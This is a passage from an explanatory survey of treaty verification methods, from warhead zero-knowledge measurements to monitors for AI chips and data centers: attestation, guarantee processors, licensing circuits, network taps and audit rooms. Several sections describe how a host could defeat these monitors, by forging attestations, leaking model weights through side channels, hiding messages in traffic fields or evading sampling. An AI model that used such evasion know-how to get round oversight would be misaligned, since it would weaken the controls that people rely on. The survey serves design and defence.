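In 2017, Marleau expected the inspector could have full access to the data as they came in. The 2025 procedure hides the counts, which limits what a misaligned object could reveal. The counter and its two alarms therefore form a small information barrier, with far less to authenticate than the computers in TRIS.

The comparison still needs a trusted reference item, but Marleau points out that once inspectors have compared an object with that item, they can use the object as the reference for others. This would reduce the need to bring the original to every inspection, if inspectors maintain chain of custody over its substitute.

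In the first test, at Livermore, identical plutonium oxide hemispheres gave a steady count and different objects did not. For a later test, the team moved matched radiation sources in circles to imitate rings, with equal rings representing a genuine pair and rings whose radii differed by 2 centimetres representing a mismatch. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues report in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025) that twenty trials supported their model's predictions. They judged the alarm rates high enough "to encourage treaty compliance", which is a lower standard than catching every mismatch.

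In August 2025, the team took CONFIDANTE and COGNIZANT to Pantex. They measured two assemblies that resembled nuclear weapons but had no explosives or electrical parts, and demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. If Pantex had no identical pair, the team planned to create the match by measuring one assembly twice. Such a match would not show how the system handles the small differences between real warheads of the same type.

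CONFIDANTE detects only the radiation that objects emit on their own. Vavrek and colleagues noted in 2018 that Sandia had not shown that CONFIDANTE could reject a fake containing a neutron source of similar shape and strength. Other groups have combined its live comparison with an external beam. *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification* (Goldston, Gläser and colleagues) proposes adding a printed complement to a live neutron image, or viewing two such images through a rotating mask like Sandia's. Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues put a physical mask directly on the imaging screen in *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* (2024).

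### A neural network instead of a reference item

Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy want to remove the reference item. Their paper, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, simulates a neutron source that splits uranium-235 nuclei in the warhead. The resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes on their way to 1,024 bubble detectors. The host fills 60 percent of the holes in a secret random pattern, which scrambles the image. A trained neural network then decides whether the counts come from a real warhead.

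The two parties would train the network together on simulated warheads and fakes, using data the host declares. Some of the fakes had uranium enriched to 49 percent instead of 96, and others lacked 4 of the model warhead's 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium if their mass and enrichment match those of a warhead. Lyu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method does not depend on secret design details. It also means the network performs an attribute test, with the usual weakness that a host could hand over loose uranium and keep the warhead.

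The wall may not hide everything either. It always blocks about the same share of neutrons, so an inspector who sees the counts could probably estimate the amount of uranium from their total. The inspector would also have to trust a trained network, which is far harder to inspect than a row of bubble tubes. Lyu and colleagues give no error rates and have not tested the system outside simulations.

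### Committing to warhead records

Cryptography can also protect a country's declarations about its warheads. In 2005, a US National Academies report suggested that countries exchange hashes of their full stockpile declarations and reveal the contents gradually. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends this idea to a "Warhead Passport", a running record of each warhead's movements, repairs and eventual dismantlement.

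Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of service for maintenance at Pantex. It logs the time, place, operation and other details, and sends Russia a cryptographic commitment to the entry. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that its date is later than the previous entry's. Computing the proof takes about 37 minutes, but Russia can check it in less than 25 milliseconds. Russia doesn't learn which warhead the entry describes or where the warhead is.

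Russia can challenge an entry at agreed intervals and ask for particular details, such as the location. Details changed after the commitment would no longer match it. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, which Russia can request to link two entries to the same warhead.

Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the system uses an American and a Russian function side by side. A country would have to defeat both to alter an old entry unnoticed. But a weakness in either function could expose the data, so using two doesn't help secrecy in the same way.

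The proofs show that the records follow the rules but don't show that they are true. Perry and Zhukov rely on the inventories both countries already keep. They argue that a false second set of records would be risky, because a government could lose track of its own weapons or foreign intelligence could notice the discrepancy. This is a reasonable argument for warheads in the inventory, but not for one the host left out from the start. Perry and Zhukov expect on-site inspections to accompany the exchange, but an inspector at the declared location would still need a measurement to confirm that the container holds a warhead.

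## Monitors built into AI chips

A computation leaves little behind once it ends, whereas a warhead still emits radiation when the inspector arrives. An inspector who wants to know what an AI chip computed last month therefore needs a record from that time. Several designers propose that the chip, or a second processor beside it, should keep this record and release only an agreed result. The host would have the chips in its own data center for years, so, as with an information barrier for warheads, the host has to certify these monitors and the inspector has to authenticate them.

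### Signed statements from the chip

Some processors can already produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of the software they are running. Cloud customers use attestations to check that a data center's operator has not altered the machine that handles their data. Details vary, but the usual process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, which stays in protected memory, and publishes the matching public key.
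2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads.
3. The inspector sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its private key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

TRIS checked its software in a similar way, but its inspectors compared the result with one from an identical processor they trusted. An attestation instead depends on a private key stored in the host's own machine, so a host that extracts the key can sign a false statement about any software.

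Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe efforts by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, to extend attestation to model training. In EQTY Lab's approach, the processors use built-in keys to sign a record of the code and data that the developer loads. In the simplest version of such a scheme, the developer gives an auditor the full logs, and the signatures show that they are genuine, but this exposes the developer's secrets. In a more advanced version, software on the machine would act as an information barrier by checking the logs and signing a certificate that states only that the run complied.

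Even if every certificate is genuine, the host may have withheld some. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests that each chip could keep a secure count of its certificates, or that each certificate could record the computing time it covers. Suppose a host declares 1,000 chips that ran continuously for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, but its certificates add up to only 500,000. The host then has to explain the missing 220,000. This check works only if the inspector has a reliable count of the chips from another source.

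The host could also disguise what a program does. For example, it could encode the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary-looking output and send them out of a cluster. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised models and data as an open problem.

The hardware is an even bigger concern for the inspector. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim that its version resists sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations from current processors, so a signed statement from a machine in the host's possession is not enough evidence by itself. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but fixing a flaw in the circuits requires replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million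 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The H100 also has counters that record how many arithmetic operations it performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because they are debugging tools that firmware can access. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation, where data centers cooperate.

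### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring each AI chip with a separate processor. It is the first of three reports on the idea, known as FlexHEG, for ARIA, a British government research agency. A small "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip and could read everything entering or leaving the chip. Because this processor has a narrow task, its makers could publish its entire design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

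Petrie and Aarne list several things the guarantee processor could measure, including the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, operation counters and power use. An untrusted AI chip could report false counts, so they favour an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the only path into the chip. The guarantee processor can then read incoming data and instructions without relying on the AI chip. It also needs to monitor traffic between chips, because a single chip's work may look like standard matrix multiplication whatever the cluster is training.

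The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. The figures below are for an H100 and include Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates of the cost of encrypting each type of traffic.

| Connection | Data per second | Encryption cost, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the chip's memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |
| To neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
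| To the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |

A monitor on the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the data center, would be the cheapest to run. It could be installed in existing machines as a replacement part, but it would monitor only the data sent through it unless it could also read the chip's memory. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

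The devices would combine their measurements before releasing anything. Suppose 10,000 of them each count 8 × 10²⁰ operations in a training run, for a total of 8 × 10²⁴. The inspector might receive a signed certificate that the run stayed below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. As with a mass threshold for plutonium, the inspector would not learn the exact total.

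Each device would hold its own private key for signing certificates. To check one another's signatures, the devices need a list of public keys, which today usually comes from the manufacturer. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party overseeing production publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists.

Other keys would control the rules a guarantee processor follows. The processor would accept new software only if the right parties had signed it, and these could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. The designers also suggest that it could block the AI chip if no update arrives within, say, three months. The parties that sign updates could then shut down the host's data center by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues point out that states could choose a version that only verifies claims and can't block anything.

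### Years in the host's hands

Like the steel can of TRIS, the case would contain conductors that reveal a cut. If the case were cut, the device would erase its private key and could also destroy the AI chip. The case has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a recent Nvidia chip, so air or liquid may have to pass through its walls. A larger case around many chips would be quicker to design, but it would contain more parts that might fail, and opening it for repairs would weaken the inspector's evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

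Petrie and colleagues want cases that can resist even highly motivated states, but in the second report, Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current cases. They counted four products with the highest rating under an American standard for secure cryptographic devices. Nobody had publicly broken these products, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

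Petrie and Aarne argue that, for verification, the case only needs to reveal tampering, because inspectors can examine a random sample. Ansari also recommends this standard and compares it to IAEA inspections. The standard seems reasonable where cheating requires altering thousands of chips, as a large secret training run would. It is less reassuring about theft, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Johnston and Warner's experience with seals also suggests that inspectors may overlook signs of tampering.

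Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to produce a guarantee processor that rivals would accept. The rivals could examine an existing design, develop a new one together, or each build a processor to the same specification. In the last case, all data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden switch in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. This resembles Sandia's proposal for alternating modules from the two parties. But either party could stop the other's AI chips by deliberately making its own processor give a different output. The processors would also need a case that both parties trust, or one case inside another.

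The designers hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That was optimistic by their own estimates, since they expected new AI chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from leading AI development. Replacement parts for existing machines would take less time to deploy. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development. An essay by one of the FlexHEG authors for the American think tank IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, that would aim to produce a mature prototype.

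### Licensing circuits

Instead of protecting one monitor with a strong case, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small licensing circuits throughout the AI chip. Each one controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic, and works as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
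2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the licence with a public key that is wired into the chip, then increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit blocks the function it controls.

Each licensing circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. To use the chip without a licence, a host would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions beside them. The host can't steal a signing key from the chip, because the chip holds only the public key. This is an advantage over attestation and FlexHEG, where a host that extracts one private key can use it to produce false certificates.

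However, the circuits count operations without identifying the program, so an inspector could learn how much computing the host had requested, but not whether the host used it to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular models or keep a signed log of what ran.

The host's main concern is who holds the authoriser's key. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign, to guard against theft or misuse. But if the signers are two rivals, the host can license itself when either signature is enough, and the inspector can shut down the host's chips when both are required. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a few of the host's own chips issue the licences and the inspector monitors those chips' communications, so the inspector would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

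The random numbers could also become a side channel, because a host can't distinguish them from encrypted data. Petrie estimates that a chip must output about 10 kilobytes to request a licence, and acknowledges the risk of a leak. If 100,000 chips each sent that much every day, together they could leak a gigabyte a day. A model of one terabyte, roughly a trillion weights at one byte each, would take 1,000 days to leak. But if each chip had 10,000 circuits that each sent a 16-byte number, its output would be 160 kilobytes, and the same model could leak in about two months.

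One of Petrie's alternative designs would largely close this channel, although he proposes it for another reason. It replaces the random number with the circuit's serial number and a count of the licences the circuit has used. The host could then predict every bit of that output and block anything that didn't match.

### When the inspector's side built the chip

At Los Alamos and Sarov, the host built the measuring system, so the host was the main suspect. With AI chips, the builder may be from the inspecting country. If China runs American-designed chips and the United States inspects them, China has to worry about what the designer put inside them. The table shows how each country's doubts depend on where the chip comes from.

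| Designed in | Running in | China's main doubt | The United States' main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Hidden spying or shutdown features | Tampering after delivery |
| United States | United States | A hidden switch that falsifies results | Little about the chip itself |
| China | China | Little about the chip itself | A hidden switch that falsifies results |

If both countries used American chips, China would have to check the same design for leaks when it was the host and for false results when it was the inspector. Manufacturing complicates this further, because a chip's designer often hires a company in another country to make it.

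China raised the first of these doubts publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against adding backdoors or "kill switches" in future. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia's denial included nothing China could test. A government with these suspicions would probably object to a foreign-built licensing circuit too, since such a circuit can shut down a chip even when it works as described.

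Publishing the design would help but wouldn't remove every doubt. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, even though both were public. They therefore want the parties to justify each design choice to one another. They expect this to be harder for the case than for the processor, because engineers can prove properties of software and logic mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

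### Why hidden alterations are hard to find

Even if both parties accept the design, someone has to check that the finished chip matches it, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. *COVERT* (2026) explains that existing methods for finding hidden alterations rely on an unaltered chip for comparison, full access to the design, or design changes that make testing easier. The buyer of a commercial processor has none of these.

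Since functional tests are unlikely to set off a hidden switch, some testers look instead for small differences in power use or timing. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says these methods can detect alterations no smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. Even at the better limit, they would miss an addition of fewer than 8 million transistors to an H100. The methods may have improved since 2015, but they would need to be more than 10,000 times as sensitive to reveal a switch made of a few hundred transistors.

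Inspectors can also remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph them with an electron microscope, but this can miss changes to the dopants, small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Such changes can alter a circuit's behaviour without moving a wire or changing a transistor's outline. The 2015 paper describes them as detectable in theory but extremely difficult to find in practice, especially in large modern chips. It also cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer. Dorschel and colleagues note that some microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but expect uniform images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to get.

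*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, describes the best public test of ordinary imaging. Researchers photographed four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so a colleague made 40 small changes to the drawings. The team then searched for mismatches between the photographs and the drawings without knowing where the changes were. Its software found 37 of them, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

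Even at that low false-alarm rate, a guarantee processor with a million cells would produce about 330 false alarms, which analysts could examine individually, but an AI chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. Leading AI chips are also made on processes below 7 nanometres, much finer than the process on which the software missed alterations.

Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a better method. They found every alteration and reduced the false alarms on three of the four chips. But a skilled attacker would choose different alterations from those in the original test. All four chips had cells that looked alike but had different functions, and these cells were most common at 28 nanometres. Sharper versions of the same images might not help distinguish them, because the similarity comes mainly from the cells themselves.

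Their demonstration used Ibex, an open-source processor core that is also the core of OpenTitan, which the FlexHEG paper suggests as one possible basis for the guarantee processor. Inspectors may therefore miss some alterations even in a small, public design. Designers can identify the confusable cells in advance and avoid them with little effect on the chip's size or speed. This is a strong argument for designing a new guarantee processor rather than using an existing chip, whose cells were not chosen with inspection in mind.

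### Sampling chips and monitoring factories

High-resolution imaging without a particle accelerator normally destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and with only one, to 0.1 percent.

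Sampling therefore protects the inspector better than the host, because a government hiding a large training run needs many altered chips, while a spy might need only one in the right data center. To make such spying harder, Aarne and Petrie propose distributing devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't send an altered one to a chosen target. As with copies of a warhead barrier, sampling doesn't help if the examination can't reveal the alteration.

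Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed up imaging. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and inspectors could take apart a separate copy of the chip for each layer and photograph all the layers at once, but this uses up many expensive chips. Inspectors could also image only a known security component, which assumes that the rest of the chip can't interfere with that component.

Monitoring production would leave fewer opportunities to alter the chips. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, each bloc would have staff in the factory, and cameras would run continuously. Some machines would make only the approved design unless an international body authorised a change. Each chip would go to a randomly chosen independent facility for testing. An attacker would have to get past several of these checks, but the plan is untested.

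At a 2026 event recorded in NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a non-destructive method that detects tampering using measurements factories already collect on the production line. The method could cover every chip rather than a sample, but an inspector would need confidence that the factory had not falsified the measurements.

The survey *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that no single technique provides enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. For example, a guarantee processor might get full factory monitoring and detailed imaging, while an ordinary power controller might get routine tests. The survey also proposes neutral verification bodies and ways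 for companies to share production data without disclosing trade secrets.

A neutral body may be hard to create. Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG partly because they doubted that the major powers would agree on a third party to inspect their AI work, yet FlexHEG needs an international body to oversee production. Overseeing production is easier than inspecting AI work, since an inspector in a chip factory doesn't see anyone's model weights or customer records. Rival states could also send their own inspectors and repeat one another's tests, so they wouldn't have to trust the body.

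None of this oversight can be applied to chips already in data centers. Inspectors could take apart a sample of them, but they would have no record of how the others were made and often no access to the design. For this reason, Baker and colleagues also consider monitors outside the chip, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the need for a chip that both parties trust.

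## Network monitors and an audit room built from each side's own equipment

Inspectors who can't be sure what is inside an AI chip could monitor the cables around it instead. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for this in April 2026, and two months later Cankaya extended it into a complete inspection system. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) advises researchers to stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Each side would instead rely on its own equipment and check what the other side's equipment sends out.

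The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, published the paper as a draft to attract corrections. Readers of the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, supplied several. Cankaya wants a system that works with existing AI chips, takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had already proposed combining simple monitoring hardware with a separate data center for confidential computations, and judged this possible within a few years. But both sides would have had to verify that data center, a step Cankaya tries to avoid.

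### The argument from warheads

Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes one review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

The quotation appears to come from *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), to which Cankaya links. The paper is an MIT research article rather than a review, and it presents a way to protect warhead measurements without electronics or software, so its authors had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronic barriers. Vavrek and colleagues, including two of the same authors, later wrote that the absence of hidden functions in such a barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Kütt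 and Glaser, who are not part of the MIT group, reached a similar conclusion.

Still, the history is weaker evidence than Cankaya's summary implies, because no treaty has yet required two rival governments to agree on a barrier. The exception for minimal chips is also optimistic, since no pair of rivals has accepted even a device as simple as Princeton's Apple IIe. The record justifies looking for a design without a shared processor, but it doesn't prove a shared processor is impossible.

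### One request's path through the system

The design divides a data center's chips into sealed groups, or pods, of perhaps a few hundred each. Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running in one of these pods.

1. The question enters the pod through a monitored link. The chips compute an answer and send it back the same way.
2. An optical splitter copies the light in the fibre, so that a tap on the link receives everything that goes in or out.
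3. The tap hashes the data in blocks and sends the inspector only the hashes.
4. The host keeps the data, along with a list of what each range of hashes represents, such as an answer or a file download.
5. Weeks later, the inspector picks a random sample of hashes, which happens to include this exchange.
6. The host delivers the matching data to an isolated audit room in the same building. Computers there hash the data again to confirm that the host hasn't changed anything.
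7. The audit computers run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the rules allowed this use.
8. If the two sides' computers reach the same verdict, it goes to both parties. When nothing is wrong, it may contain no more than the hashes that the inspector picked.

As in the proposed hash-based declarations of warheads, the hashes fix the data in advance without revealing them. The tap needs only simple fixed circuits, because it hashes whatever passes without having to recognise a question or a file. The contents are identified later in the audit room. The host could mislabel a range of hashes in its list, but the audit would reveal this if the inspector picked that range.

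The host could also hide a message in certain fields of the network traffic, such as port numbers. Cankaya and colleagues would add an "active warden", a device that overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could hide a message in them too, so the parties generate them together. To generate a single digit, for example, the host might commit to a 7 and the inspector to a 5. They then reveal both numbers, add them and keep the last digit, 2. Neither can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

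A tap on the outside link makes it hard for the host to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the computation.

### How each side checks the other's equipment

Both parties have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these contain no digital logic. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If that isn't enough, either party can remove a component without notice and take it to a laboratory. The table shows how the parties check the rest.

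| Equipment | Who relies on it | What the other party fears | How the other party checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Inspector | It sends out more than hashes | The host gets a copy of the output and recomputes the hashes |
| Output gateway | Host | It alters or drops hashes | The inspector's device gets a copy of what the gateway forwarded |
| Audit computers | Each party has its own | They leak secrets or give false verdicts | All the computers must produce the same output |

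The output gateway is necessary because a correct hash can still carry a hidden message. The inspector's tap could vary the timing or wavelength of its light, and the host wouldn't detect this by recomputing the hash. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any hidden modulation, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random intervals. The tap doesn't add timestamps, since their last digits could encode data, so both parties record when the hashes arrive.

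The inspector's requests enter the audit room through a link that should carry nothing back. An optical isolator, which passes light in only one direction, can enforce this. For more assurance, the parties can use a transmitter with no light sensor at one end and a receiver with no laser at the other. The host can also put splitters on the link to check for any signal going the wrong way.

Sandia's Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier also divided the equipment between the parties, but ran the inspector's firmware on the host's chip. In Cankaya's design, each party can get an answer it can trust without running its software on a processor supplied by the other.

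This avoids the need for a shared chip, but the inspector's taps and audit computers would still spend years in the host's building, where the host could try to alter them. Cankaya doubts that seals alone would stop a capable state, and relies on cameras, guards from varied backgrounds and random inspections. Warhead inspectors found chain of custody hard to maintain even for a few days, and a data center might need hundreds of taps. It is also unclear how an inspector's device would raise an alarm if the host's gateway altered its hashes, since the alarm would have to leave the building too. Cankaya lists this as an open question, along with how to install and power the equipment securely.

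### The audit room

Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers in the audit room: one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They might fill as few as three server racks. Splitters give each set the same inputs, and nothing leaves until the outputs match. The sets need different hardware and software, because a shared flaw could make them all produce the same wrong result.

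Cankaya cites the warhead systems CIVET and TRIS as precedents for a room that takes in secrets and releases only a verdict. The audit room would hold far more valuable data than either system, including model weights and customers' conversations. It would also let a computer that the inspector controls read that data. To protect the host, that computer can't send anything out unless the other computers produce the same output.

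But the inspector's computer could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, because the inspector would notice that the release was blocked. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes a limit on the number of faults. The limit would have to be strict, because the choice of which audits to disrupt also carries information. If the computer disrupts one of 1,000 audits, its choice of audit can convey about 10 bits. Ten faults in 1,000 audits could convey about 78 bits, and a second such round would bring the total above the 128 bits of a common type of encryption key.

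### Using a fast processor without trusting it

Rerunning a large AI model takes fast chips, which neither party may be able to make or inspect for itself. Cankaya therefore splits each party's audit equipment in two. A small, simple computer that the party trusts (the "instructor") controls a fast commercial chip that the party doesn't trust (the "executor").

Suppose the host says that approved model A produced a certain answer, and the record of that computation contains the value 417. The instructor gives the executor model A and the customer's question, but not the 417. If the executor returns 417, the claim holds. If the host had secretly used model B and recorded 522, a correct run of model A would not return 522. A rigged executor would have to return 522 to cover for the host, but nobody has given it that number.

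This works only if the expected value, 522, doesn't reach the executor some other way. The host supplies the model and the question, so if it had also tampered with the chip, it could hide the value in those files. The inspector would do better to choose the executor at random from ordinary commercial stock and have the instructor strip out any data the computation doesn't need.

The instructor has a precedent in TrustGuard, a design by Princeton researchers in which a simple "sentry" rechecks a complex processor's arithmetic before releasing the results. According to Cankaya, their prototype sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the design is correct. TrustGuard assumes a single sentry that everyone trusts, whereas the audit room would have one for each party.

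### What a clean sample shows

The inspector can't afford to recompute everything, so the design relies on random samples. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of records are in violation, the chance that 300 checks miss them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. If all 300 checks are clean, the inspector can therefore be about 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 1 percent of the records. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so 3,000 clean checks lower it to 0.1 percent.

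These limits don't depend on the size of the data center, so auditing a larger one takes no more work. But the same percentage allows more violations in a larger data center. The last column applies the limits to Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day.

| Clean checks | Violations below (95% confidence) | Requests per day that could still break the rules |
|---|---|---|
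| 100 | 2.95% | 500 million |
| 300 | 0.99% | 170 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 51 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |

Sampling therefore catches large-scale violations much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a government makes 10,000 forbidden requests a day, perhaps to plan cyberattacks. An inspector who checks 3,000 requests a day has about a 0.2 percent chance of picking at least one of them. After a year of daily checks, the chance is only about 47 percent.

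The arithmetic also holds only if the host's records cover all its work, the host can't predict or influence the inspector's choice, and the audit recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only half of them, 300 clean checks support a limit of 2 percent rather than 1 percent. If the hashes cover only some of the data centers, the limit applies only to those.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative

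Cankaya's second option would remove the audit room. The host would compute a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model, which it has committed to but not revealed, produced the recorded answer from the recorded question. The inspector's computers would check the proof without handling the host's data.

The difficulty is the time needed to generate a proof. Cankaya's benchmark is zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself requires about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which an A100 could finish in roughly 0.2 seconds at full speed, so the proof takes several thousand times as long as the computation it proves.

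With random sampling, this may still be practical. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce 3,000. But leading models are much larger. Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger needs only 10 times as much work per proof, because the work rose more slowly than model size in zkLLM's tests. That may not hold at larger sizes, since the host has to process every weight to build the proof. The table compares this assumption with one in which the work rises in proportion to model size.

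| Model | Time per proof on one chip | Chips for 3,000 proofs a day | Share of 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | 28 | 0.014% |
| 100 times larger, Cankaya's assumption | 8,030 seconds | 280 | 0.14% |
| 100 times larger, proportional cost | 80,300 seconds | 2,800 | 1.4% |

Even the last row comes close to Cankaya's target of 1 percent of the hardware's cost. But 2,048 tokens is only about 1,500 words, and AI agents often process far more in one task. However, specialised hardware should make proofs 10 to 100 times faster, according to a survey that Cankaya cites.

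Accuracy is another obstacle. These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so zkLLM proves a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed. Nobody has yet built a proof that reproduces a chip's rounding exactly. Most systems also require the host to publish its model's architecture, which companies treat as a secret. And a proof that model A wrote an answer doesn't show that the answer was permitted. For that, the proof would also have to cover the program that judges the answer, which would take more computation.

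### Computations that don't repeat exactly

The audit room can check a recorded answer only if repeating the computation gives the same result. On AI chips it may not, because with rounding, the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

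If an inspector accepted small differences, the host could hide messages in them, so Cankaya wants the host to record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the host divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last changes while a model answers requests, and the host can log it as a single number.

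A reader of the forum version called this "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" because one unpredictable component anywhere would prevent a match, and any software update could introduce one. The reader expected the burden to push both honest and dishonest work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that most software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that developers want repeatability anyway because it makes training more stable. Cankaya had also tested repeatability by repeating runs, including on different hardware.

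The reader conceded the point for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends on all the previous ones and an inspector can't easily recheck one in isolation. Cankaya agreed that training is a different problem. The paper's author would start with answers to requests and audit finished models until methods for training are ready. The lack of such methods is a large gap, because a treaty to slow AI development would probably focus mainly on training.

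### Work that escapes the taps

An inspector can't learn anything from the taps about a data center they don't know exists. One reader objected that the parties need a trusted way of tracking chips before any of this is useful. Cankaya accepts this in a reply on the forum version, but treats the problem as outside the paper's scope and more political than technical. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but an inspector can't use the sampling limits to draw conclusions about a country's AI work as a whole until someone counts its chips.

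Another reader asked about training runs spread over several data centers, where the links between buildings carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya suggested sampling those links at random, so the host can't predict which fibre the inspector will examine or when. Cankaya also expected larger data centers to make such runs unnecessary.

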